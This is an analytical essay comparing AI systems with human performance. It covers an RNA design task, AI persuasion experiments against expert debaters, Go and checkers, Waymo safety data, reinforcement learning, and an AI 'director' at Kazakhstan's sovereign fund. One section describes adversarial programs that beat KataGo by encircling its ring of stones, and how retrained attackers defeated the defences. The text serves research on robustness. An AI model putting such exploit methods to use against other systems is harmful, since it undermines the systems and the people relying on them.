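The same document describes a biology task from an outside company, the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics. Each participant gets a set of RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones to score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for this kind of work. It marked the models' answers the same way as the people's, and the data are unpublished, which largely rules out the possibility that the models saw them in training.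 On this task, Claude Opus 5 is still within the human range, near the top. Its average over eight attempts beat three-quarters of the participants but did not beat the best one. Its best attempt beat that person on one measure, predicting the scores of the top sequences.

### Persuasion

The fullest comparison of AI with human experts outside games is on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The researchers work at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, and the companies whose models they tested were not involved in running the experiments.

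In the three experiments on opinions, each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side, minus the shift among people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Their shift, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
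| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average after the researchers adjusted for luck.

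AI's lead over the elite debaters was 4.6 points, larger than the 3.6 points separating those debaters from random members of the public.

Much of that lead comes from typing speed. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to about the debaters' length and pace, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.6. The slowed-down models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion across all the groups. Accuracy mattered less, since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

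The lead is real, because speed helps anyone using these models in text chat. But the result isn't evidence that AI makes better arguments, sentence for sentence, than a world-class debater. The rules may also have slowed people down more than real life would, because nobody could paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7. Months later, by September 2026, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

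The study measured the margin at only one point in time, so it doesn't show when AI passed human level. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which earlier AI systems were about as persuasive as people on average. Their own experiments began in October 2025. Together, these suggest that AI went from average human level to beyond expert level in two or three years, though the review covered different tasks and mostly much weaker systems.

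### How much of the Go pattern is here?

No single test of general-purpose models shows the whole pattern seen in Go, where programs spent decades at amateur level, passed the professionals in months, and then built a large lead over every human player.

Models improved faster on GPQA than programs did at Go, because they didn't stall for decades between the level of outsiders and that of experts. All three conditions that sped up the last stage in Go were present from the start: models had already learned a lot from text, companies were increasing their spending enormously, and training by reward on checkable answers was ready to use. But GPQA can't show how fast models improved after passing the experts. The best score rose from 77.3 to 87.7 percent between September and December 2024, and the next 8.6 points took 21 months, a slowdown due more to the test than to the models.

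The training-code task comes closest to the complete pattern, because models passed the human score quickly and kept improving on a scale that could measure their further gains. The persuasion results show a large margin over humans, but not when models reached the human level or how quickly they moved past it. The results for ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness, GDPval and the RNA task show only that models approached human scores rapidly or placed near the top of the human range.

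The part of the claim with the least evidence is that models keep improving after they pass the human score. FrontierMath Erdős might help test this because it consists of open problems, which no one has solved, so each solution goes beyond what people have managed. It still wouldn't measure how far models are ahead of people, as Elo does, because mathematicians have worked for years on some open problems and barely looked at others.

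The humans in these comparisons were also weaker than in Go, where AI finished passing human level by beating the world's top-ranked player. The training-code task compares Claude with what one skilled researcher does in a working day, and the ARC-AGI-2 comparison is with an average test-taker. Only the persuasion study compared models with world champions, who had won in spoken debate but competed here by typing.

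## What keeps a system near or below human level?

An AI system may stop improving near human level because the best people already do almost as well as possible, or because it doesn't get quick, reliable feedback on its performance. Its training may only make it more consistent at things it could already do. It may also be far better than people at most of a task but worse overall because it fails badly at the rest.

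### How much room is there above the best players?

In draughts, the best human was already close to perfect play. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) counts only three losses for Marion Tinsley between 1950 and 1991. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) gives a total of seven by 1995, out of tens of thousands of games. In 1992 Tinsley beat the program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

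Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. They worked backwards from the end of the game to find the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached positions with known results. They could skip most of the game's 500 billion billion positions because they only had to show that each side always has some way to avoid losing.

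In draughts, a perfect player wins only through its opponent's mistakes, so it might beat the champion in one game in ten and draw the rest. It would then score 55 percent, a lead of only 35 Elo points, compared with 676 for the top chess program of 2020. The draughts program Chinook also gained little from looking further ahead. ChessBase reports that it played better when it searched 19 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, than when it searched 21 or 23. Draughts still left some room above the best people, since Schaeffer and colleagues say Chinook was much stronger than all human players by 1996.

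Without a proof, it's easy to overestimate how close a player is to perfection. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) gives the example of Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Researchers checked the top two programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect, against a complete database of the game. Marvin had chosen a correct move only 82 percent of the time and Softwari 87 percent.

Nobody can build such a database for Go, so players have guessed at the distance to perfect play in handicap stones. BobMyers (2005), in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, a forum discussion, takes up a passage by the Go programmer Bruce Wilcox. Wilcox wrote that most estimates put God three ranks above top professionals, and that one professional reportedly wouldn't bet his life against God without four stones. BobMyers then tried to calculate the gap:

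1. Suppose that analysis after the game finds a winning line in half of all lost games. A professional who played that well would win 75 percent of games against an equal.
2. If a one-stone advantage in strength wins 67 percent of games and a two-stone advantage wins 83 percent, 75 percent corresponds to about 1.5 stones.
3. If perfect play is three times as far above professionals as their own analysis is, it is 4.5 stones above them.

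Another player replied that commentators often find improvements but don't find a clear win nearly that often. The factor of three is also just a guess.

In 2019 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly said that AI would never be able to beat top players who had a four-stone handicap. Sorin (2019), in *3 stones handicap against AI*, asked other Go players whether he was right. One pointed out that if the best humans were only three stones short of perfect play, no program could ever give them four stones and win. Another suggested that professionals might be "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil". A program that exploited people's typical mistakes could overcome a larger handicap than one that simply played the best moves.

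Shin, by then the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, a head start that Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values at about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Some analysts had suggested that even six stones might be necessary, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

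The time limits favoured Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *Korean Go player Shin Jin-seo, 9 dan, defeats the AI KataGo* (2026) reports that he had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Professionals do much worse in fast games. Lantz writes in *go lives* that the program FineArt gives professionals a two-stone handicap in online games with a minute a move, and wins about 90 percent of them. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with a two-stone handicap. He said afterwards that he still wasn't confident he could do so consistently.

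If perfect play is three or four stones above the best professionals, a two-stone lead is at least half of the largest lead possible. But those estimates date from before professionals trained with AI. The commentator Park Jung-sang said that without the past ten years of such training, even three stones would have been difficult. The best professionals are now stronger, so the old estimates may no longer apply.

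Yudkowsky thinks people are bad at judging how much better than them others could be. His parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is about Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player who believes he has reached a "top tier" where nobody is really better than anybody else. He gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master. International Masters are rated at least 2,400, so to have that chance he would need a rating of about 2,330, far above his own. He loses and blames luck, because he didn't see the decisive capture coming. He can tell that the master plays faster, but he isn't good enough to see that the master's moves are better.

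The parable illustrates that someone can know all the main ideas in a field and still be far from its limit. It doesn't show where the limit is, though, and Tinsley was near the limit in checkers.

*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) considers how well a task suits the human brain. Brains are very inefficient at arithmetic, so a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of thousand-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. They are better suited to chess, and IBM needed 480 custom chips to narrowly beat Garry Kasparov. Newman sees no evidence that people are near a limit in areas such as managing research or finding the principle behind a set of data, though he accepts that they could be. Evolution didn't select for those skills, and the rare achievements of people like Einstein suggest to him that much more is possible.

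This is a reasonable argument about science, but we can't judge from it how hard it will be to build a system that uses the extra room. Newman himself expects AI to take longest to catch up on the tasks that suit people best.

### Slow feedback and self-driving cars

A Go program gets the result at the end of every game, and it can play millions of games against itself. Useful feedback is much rarer in driving. A driver can do something dangerous hundreds of times before it causes a crash, and people in the United States drive roughly 80 million miles for each traffic death.

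Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving it would take to show that automated cars cause fewer deaths than people. If *p* is the number of deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about

e^(−*pn*).

If a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of having no deaths falls to 5 percent when *pn*, the expected number of deaths, is about 3. At the American rate used in this calculation, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years, and they would have to drive further if even one death occurred. Changing the software during that time could also make the earlier miles less relevant.

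Alexander remarked in 2017 that self-driving cars had stalled within the human range. Since then, Waymo's cars have done much better than the average driver on less serious crashes, which are common enough to compare. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel to estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse, though the second figure is based on only a handful of crashes.

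The researchers work for Waymo, but insurance data are consistent with their findings. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

Both studies compare Waymo with typical human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so they don't show that its cars are safer than a careful, experienced driver. The cars also drove only in areas Waymo had chosen and mapped, and 56.7 million miles is far too few to compare death rates by RAND's standard. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, a mistake most drivers know to avoid.

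Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, about sixteen years before the crash results of 2025. Poor feedback is only one reason it took so long, as a company also has to be much more careful with a car than with a Go program. But Waymo's record shows that a system can pass the average person even when the most important failures are too rare to learn from directly.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

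Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has a different limit, because it can only reward solutions that the model already finds some of the time. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested how much this matters by comparing language models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Each model tried the same problem many times, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

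If a model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Imagine a test with one easier problem and one harder one. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Easier problem, each attempt | Harder problem, each attempt | Average score with 1 attempt | Average score with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
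| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes this model eight times better on a single attempt, but the model loses its rare solutions to the harder problem. Yue and colleagues found the same general pattern. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had enough attempts. They concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

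With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. The researchers therefore read some of the solutions to the hardest mathematics problems and found valid reasoning in most of those they read. Luck also doesn't explain the programming results well, because it's very hard to guess a working program.

Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual, over 2,000 steps, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles, mathematics and code. On some puzzles, the original model failed every time while the trained one often succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the trained model gained little or even did worse when given many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict.

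A smaller experiment suggests that models might develop new abilities by learning to combine operations they already know. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on text, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model could then apply longer sequences that it hadn't practised. Ordinary training on written examples of the same problems didn't have this effect.

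These results suggest that short training on familiar problems mainly makes a model more reliable, while longer training on less familiar ones can extend its abilities. Neither result implies a limit at human level. For example, a model that finds an expert-level solution once in a hundred attempts would usually fail an exam that allows one attempt, but training that only made it reliable could raise its score above that of most people who sit the exam.

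### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs

A program can be far stronger than people in ordinary play and still have a weakness that a much weaker player can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training programs specifically to beat KataGo. *Analysing KataGo* puts these programs' success rate at over 99 percent when KataGo played without search and over 97 percent when it used some search.

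Human amateurs could easily beat these opponents. Their most successful method was to let KataGo surround a small group of their stones, then surround the ring KataGo had made. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo-based program without computer help. Shin, a far better player, needed a two-stone handicap and months of preparation to win two games out of three.

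In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these worked against known attackers. But when the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, the new attackers won about 80 to 90 percent of the games, mostly with variations on the same ring.

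KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo, so no set of three Elo ratings can predict all three results. KataGo's rating is a good guide to how it will do against someone who plays normally, but a poor one against someone who has studied its weaknesses. AI systems used in security or finance will face many people who have studied their weaknesses.

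### Long tasks and physical work

General-purpose models have often done better on short tasks than on long ones. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on research-engineering tasks from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The top AI systems scored about four times as high as human experts with a two-hour limit, but half as high with a 32-hour limit.

One reason is that mistakes add up. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. It can do better by noticing and fixing its mistakes, but models haven't always done so. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of a small vending-machine business, every model tested in 2025 had some runs in which it went off course and never recovered.

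This gap has narrowed quickly. The research group METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR's tests couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The 2025 comparison therefore no longer describes what models can do. But a 50 percent success rate is still too low for most work that nobody checks.

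The gap is larger in physical work. Robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, as cited by Margondai and colleagues. A robot can't practise in a real kitchen millions of times a day, and it can break things when it fails. Simulations help, but they don't reproduce every slippery plate or sticking drawer. Household work also depends on seeing and handling objects, which human brains do very well, so on Newman's account it should be one of the last areas where AI catches up.

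### The 2017 argument over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing for years about how suddenly AI would overtake people. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate tools and a lot of accumulated knowledge, spread across many companies. Yudkowsky thought one fairly simple system might improve very quickly.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate over "foom", his word for a very fast intelligence explosion. The program had passed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go in days. He thought this made such knowledge look like a weak barrier to fast progress in AI.

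Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer scientists had long been making simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that the important question for general intelligence was how many different tools it would take, and that success at one narrow game was little evidence about that.

Hanson was right that one game could show little. Go has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice. Progress can be much slower without these, as it has been in driving and housework. Even in Go, the adversarial attacks later exposed a gap in what the programs had learned from self-play.

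But later evidence gives less support to his view that general ability would need many separate tools. AlphaZero soon extended nearly the same method to chess and shogi. Language models then went much further, since a single model can write code, solve Olympiad problems and argue about public policy.

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth than Hanson about how much one general method could do, but language models don't support his point about human knowledge. They still start from human writing, and the method DeepMind used to learn Go without human examples hasn't worked for general ability. Language models have also taken years of rapidly growing investment by several competing companies to progress, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a single system pulling ahead in days.

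## What would an AI seat on a company board show?

A company can put an AI system on its board before the system is any good at the job, or keep it off long after it has become better than the human directors. The first appointment is therefore poor evidence of what AI can do. It could be better evidence of how much authority people are willing to give AI, though the appointments so far have given it very little.

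### The 2015 forecast

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports a survey in which executives and experts in information and communications technology estimated when 21 "tipping points" would occur. The survey drew 816 responses. The options ranged from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", and also included "never".

The share of respondents who expected "the first AI machine on a corporate board of directors" by 2025 was 45.2 percent, the lowest for any item on the list. The average expected date was 2026, but the forum excluded everyone who answered "never" from the averages.

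That omission probably matters a lot here. The average date for driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on American roads was also 2026, yet 78.2 percent of respondents expected that by 2025, 33 points more than expected an AI director by then. The most likely reason is that many more people answered "never" for the board seat. Those answers lower the percentage but don't affect the average, so the 2026 date reflects only the guesses of people who thought it would happen at all. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 expected an AI director by 2025, 25 expected one later and 30 said never. (Only the 45 is a real figure.) Among the 70 whose answers count towards the average, 64 percent expected one by 2025.

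The forum defined a tipping point as the moment when a technology reaches mainstream society. Thirteen of the 21 items fit this definition fairly well because they are quantities, such as AI performing 30 percent of corporate audits. The other eight, including the board seat, are firsts, which can happen at one unusual company without changing any other.

### Vital, Aiden Insight and SKAI

Whether an AI has already held a board seat depends on what counts as a board member. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund, appointed a program called Vital to analyse investments in biotechnology. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, write for the International Bar Association that Vital assessed more than fifty risk factors and earned voting rights on investment decisions. Their evidence for the voting rights is second-hand, from a 2017 article in Nikkei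 Asia. Even if Vital did have a vote, voting on which companies a fund should invest in is much narrower than voting as a director. Directors also oversee the managers and are legally accountable for how they do it, so it is doubtful that Vital was ever a director in that sense.

International Holding Company, a large listed company in Abu Dhabi, avoided this question in early 2024 by making its AI system, Aiden Insight, an observer without a vote. According to Axios' *AI shakes up corporate boards*, Aiden Insight is the persona of BoardNavigator, a tool that the Gulf AI company G42 built with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The tool combines a company's data with market trends and offers advice during meetings. Without its name and title, it would be hard to tell apart from other software that directors use. Bana and Julka list similar arrangements, including a pilot at Lloyds Banking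 Group and a virtual adviser called Alice Ing at an Australian real estate institute.

SKAI has a much better claim to be an AI director. It belongs to Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which controls assets worth around 40 percent of the country's GDP. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (October 2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, runs on a supercomputer inside the country and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. At the first meeting in which it took part, the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025 (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*).

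BAQ.KZ's *SKAI at Samruk-Kazyna* reports, from a government briefing in January 2026, that SKAI had by then taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items. It gave an opinion on each item and then voted. Ablaikhan Ospanov, who ran the fund's digital projects, said SKAI had voted for practically everything, as had the other members.

SKAI had therefore cast between 18 and 42 votes, nearly all of them with the rest of the board. One extra vote can change a majority decision only when the other members are tied or one vote apart, so its votes almost certainly changed no decisions, though its opinions may have influenced the discussion. Managers usually prepare proposals that a sensible board will approve, so a good director could have left this voting record, but so could a poor one or a program that agrees with whatever it reads. A vote against a proposal that later went badly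 would have been much more informative.

The fund had presented SKAI as a way to make its governance more transparent. In November 2026 the authorities arrested Zhakupov, who sat on the board with SKAI, and charged him with corruption, according to Reuters' *Kazakhstan appoints ex-Astana mayor to head sovereign wealth fund after corruption arrests* (2026). The charges don't prove that SKAI missed something, because Zhakupov may not be guilty and the case may concern matters that never came before the board.

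### Who may be a director?

The voting rights may also have had no legal basis. TASS's *Kazakhstan Finds the Appointment of an AI to a Company Board Unlawful* quotes a reply from the country's financial regulator, which an association of minority shareholders published in January 2026. Under Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person (a human being) may be a director. The regulator said this rule covers every such company, whoever owns it, and that an independent director needs professional judgement and must bear personal responsibility. The association also asked the prosecutor general for a legal opinion.

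Samruk-Kazyna kept SKAI on its list of directors anyway. The *Board of Directors* chapter of its sustainability report for 2025 lists SKAI as one of eight members, starting on 26 September 2025. The board approved that report on 11 June 2026, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *About the Report* (2026), nearly five months after the regulator's reply became public. The chapter lists only four independent directors, all of them people, although the fund had introduced SKAI as an independent member. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice from May, gives the board's size as "eight people", which matches the fund's list only if SKAI is counted as one of them.

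The fund's website still listed SKAI under *Board of Directors* in late August 2026. SKAI's position could change soon. On 1 December the government appointed a new head of the fund, and Zakon.kz's *Samruk-Kazyna and Its Companies Should Become "Pioneers"* (2026) reports that the president gave officials a month to draw up a reform of the fund.

Bana and Julka say that most jurisdictions require directors to be natural persons. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires this of every director, and German company law requires it of members of both the management board and the supervisory board. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires only that at least one of a company's directors be a natural person.

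These rules exist partly so that there is somebody to hold responsible. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and Bana and Julka stress that directors can't pass these duties on to an AI system, however much they rely on its advice. A shareholder can sue a person who neglects these duties, but it is much less clear whom to sue over an AI director's mistake. Alissa Kole, an adviser on corporate governance, told Axios that the developers would be responsible, which she thinks would upend insurance for directors.

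The date of the first AI director therefore depends heavily on the definition.

| What counts as an AI board member | Example | Year |
|---|---|---|
| A program with a vote on investments | Vital | 2014, if the later report of its voting rights is right |
| A named observer without a vote | Aiden Insight | 2024 |
| A listed member with a vote | SKAI | 2025 |
| A director whose position is lawful | None of the three | Not yet |

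The people who said in 2015 that an AI would sit on a company board within ten years were right if SKAI counts. If Vital counts, it had already happened a year before they answered. If the AI must hold the seat lawfully, they were wrong, and it could be decades before one does.

### The first AI author

Newman described a wider version of this problem in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 essay on his blog, Second Thoughts. He argues that "an AI does [X] for the first time" is an unreliable milestone when X is broad, because a fluke or a loose definition may be enough to meet it.

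Newman's example is the first published work of fiction by an AI, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, which came out in 1984. The book has 120 pages of stories, poems and imagined conversations by a program called Racter. In one passage a skipping jackal watches a crow, and the narrator wonders whether the jackal will eat it. Racter was a simple program built for this one purpose, with none of the abilities that writing a book normally takes. Newman doubts that anybody would have published the book if a person had written it. A forecaster who took it as a sign that programs were about to match human novelists would have been decades early.

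Newman suggests not counting a scientific result that was publishable only because an AI had produced it. We can apply a similar test to directors by asking whether a company would have given its software a board seat if nobody had found that newsworthy. Samruk-Kazyna unveiled SKAI to the country's president at a technology forum and advertised it as the first of its kind in the region. Samruk-Kazyna could have given its directors the same analysis without making the program a member, so publicity seems to have been at least part of the reason for the seat.

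The board seat does appear to meet one of Newman's other requirements. He prefers milestones based on real work to tests that stand in for it, because GPT-4 could pass the bar exam without being able to practise law. Running a company is real work, but an appointment only shows that somebody gave the system the title.

He also notes that AI may take over a job late, because of regulation and general friction, or early, because an employer uses it before it is ready. For company directors, the law delays the change and the appeal of being first speeds it up, but we can't assume that these effects cancel out.

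### Six human boards and one AI board

Stanislav Shekshnia of the French business school INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania led an experiment to test how well AI does a director's work. Stern (2026) describes the experiment in *Aye, robot*, an article for the magazine of Britain's Institute of Directors.

Six boards consisted of human executives and a seventh consisted of AI chatbots. All seven had the same agenda and discussed the same business problem for two hours. Independent human experts and AI assessors then marked each board under eight headings:

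- the quality of its decisions
- how easy the decisions would be to carry out
- how much the members learned from each other
- how well the directors took part
- their use of facts
- whether the process was fair and inclusive
- how deeply they explored the problem
- how well the chair did

The AI board did better than the human ones on almost everything. According to the assessors, it reached clear decisions with next steps and backup plans, cited figures from the documents and sorted out discrepancies between them during the meeting. The human boards "hesitated and circled around options without landing on a clear strategy" and made little use of the papers they had received beforehand. The AI board did worse at the informal and personal side of governance.

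The AI board's first place is useful evidence that chatbots can already handle some of a board's work. They read everything, remember the figures and keep to the agenda, which human directors often fail to do. But there was only one AI board, and if all seven boards were equally good, it would still come first one time in seven by luck. Its lead under several headings adds less evidence than it seems to, because a board that argues clearly will tend to score well under most of them.

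The marking may also have favoured the chatbots. Assessors reading a written record will notice a well-organised argument more easily than a director's sense that a manager is hiding something. AI assessors may prefer the way chatbots write, though the human experts also favoured the AI board. More importantly, nobody carried out the decisions, so the experiment can't show which board would have run the company better.

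A two-hour exercise also leaves out much of what directors do, such as deciding whether to believe the chief executive, dismissing one who is failing, and dealing with the consequences of what they approved years earlier. A group of chatbots can look better in a meeting than six groups of executives, but that is far from enough to show that one chatbot can be a better director than the people around it.

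### Appointment, parity and far beyond

A forecaster who wants to use the board seat as a milestone has three dates to consider. The first is the appointment, which is the only one that makes the news. The second is parity, when an AI system does the work as well as some stated group of directors, such as those of large listed companies. The third is when AI is far better than the best of them.

In the table below, AI reaches parity in 2029 and is far beyond human directors by 2031 in every row. Only the reason for the appointment changes. (All the dates are invented.)

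| Reason for the date | Appointment | Parity | Far beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund wants to be first | 2025 | 2029 | 2031 |
| A company waits until the system is ready | 2029 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Parliament takes a long time to change the law | 2045 | 2029 | 2031 |

The appointment date varies by twenty years across the rows, although the technology is the same in each. In the first row, the appointment comes four years before the system is good enough. In the last row, AI has been far better than human directors for fourteen years by the time an AI system can lawfully join a board.

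Boards' own concerns, as well as the law, could delay an appointment. Megan Pantelides of the consultancy Board Intelligence told Stern that many boards, especially at larger companies, aren't ready to commit fully to AI, partly because of the risk to confidential information. She also pointed out that a system that records every word of a meeting creates evidence for anyone who later sues the directors. A more capable system would have the same problem.

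Now suppose that the first AI director arrives at parity, as in the second row. The appointment wouldn't show how soon AI would pull far ahead of human directors, and the record in games gives little help in predicting it. If board work were like Go, where AlphaGo probably needed only about a year to build a very large lead, an AI that reached parity in 2029 would be far ahead around 2030. If it were like chess, where the same lead took about fourteen years, the AI wouldn't be that far ahead until about 2043.

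Unlike an Elo rating, the seat also can't show how far ahead a system is, because each director has one vote no matter how much better they are than the others.

Parity with human directors would be hard to measure. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 matters in 2025. Suppose one director judges 60 percent of such matters correctly and another 70 percent. The usual statistical tests would need about 350 decisions from each to have a good chance of telling them apart, which would take about four and a half years at that pace. Somebody would also have to know which decisions were right, and a company that approves a merger never finds out what would have happened without it.

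### What a seat does record

The case for watching board seats is that they show how much authority an AI has, which is separate from its ability. AlphaGo's rating measured how well it played, but AlphaGo had no power over anybody. A director's vote can help decide whether a company closes a factory or replaces its chief executive. People who worry about handing important decisions to machines have reason to track when that happens, even if the machines decide badly. A poor system with a deciding vote at a fund as large as Samruk-Kazyna could do a lot of harm, and its test scores would not show that it had the vote.

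A law allowing AI directors would be especially informative, because a parliament would have to settle who pays when one makes a negligent decision, whether a court can remove it, and what counts as a conflict of interest for a program. Test scores don't measure whether a society has answered those questions. A new law would also be much harder to stage for publicity than a single appointment at one fund.

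This is a good reason to track the law and the powers that companies give to AI, but a weaker reason to track the title of director. SKAI has the title and a vote, but its votes have probably decided nothing, and it was appointed without the change in the law that would have made the appointment significant. Aiden Insight has a place at the meeting but no vote.

AI can gain a great deal of influence without a board seat. Shekshnia suggests four uses for it on boards: summarising the papers, working out alternative scenarios, coaching the discussion, and taking part almost as a member. Only the last resembles a directorship. Bana and Julka describe a study at the Austrian company Giesswein in which AI joined the executives' meetings as an aid to discussion. It helped mainly by prompting them to consider options they might otherwise have missed, and it depended on people willing to question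 its output.

Executives who don't question an AI's advice could hand it far more authority than Samruk-Kazyna has. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74 percent of executives trusted business advice from AI more than advice from colleagues or friends. SAP sells AI products, so the figure deserves some suspicion. But if seven human directors always do what a chatbot recommends, the chatbot is running the company, even though only the humans are listed as directors.

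## What goes wrong when forecasts are stated relative to humans?

When researchers ask experts when AI will match people, the wording of the question can move the median answer by decades. "Human level" also doesn't specify which humans, and people can get better at a task by learning from AI.

### HLMI and AGI

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. It mainly asks them to forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues defined HLMI in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the later surveys, AI Impacts told respondents to leave aside work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge whether machines could do a task, not whether anyone would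 use them for it.

HLMI requires much more than "human level" suggests. The machine must do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so a system that beat people at everything except folding shirts would not qualify. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this "a very high bar". An earlier survey, whose definition Grace and colleagues adapted, asked about a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person.

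The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In spring 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. This standard is easier to meet than HLMI in that it leaves out mainly physical jobs, but it requires AI to outperform a professional who is better than 90% of the field.

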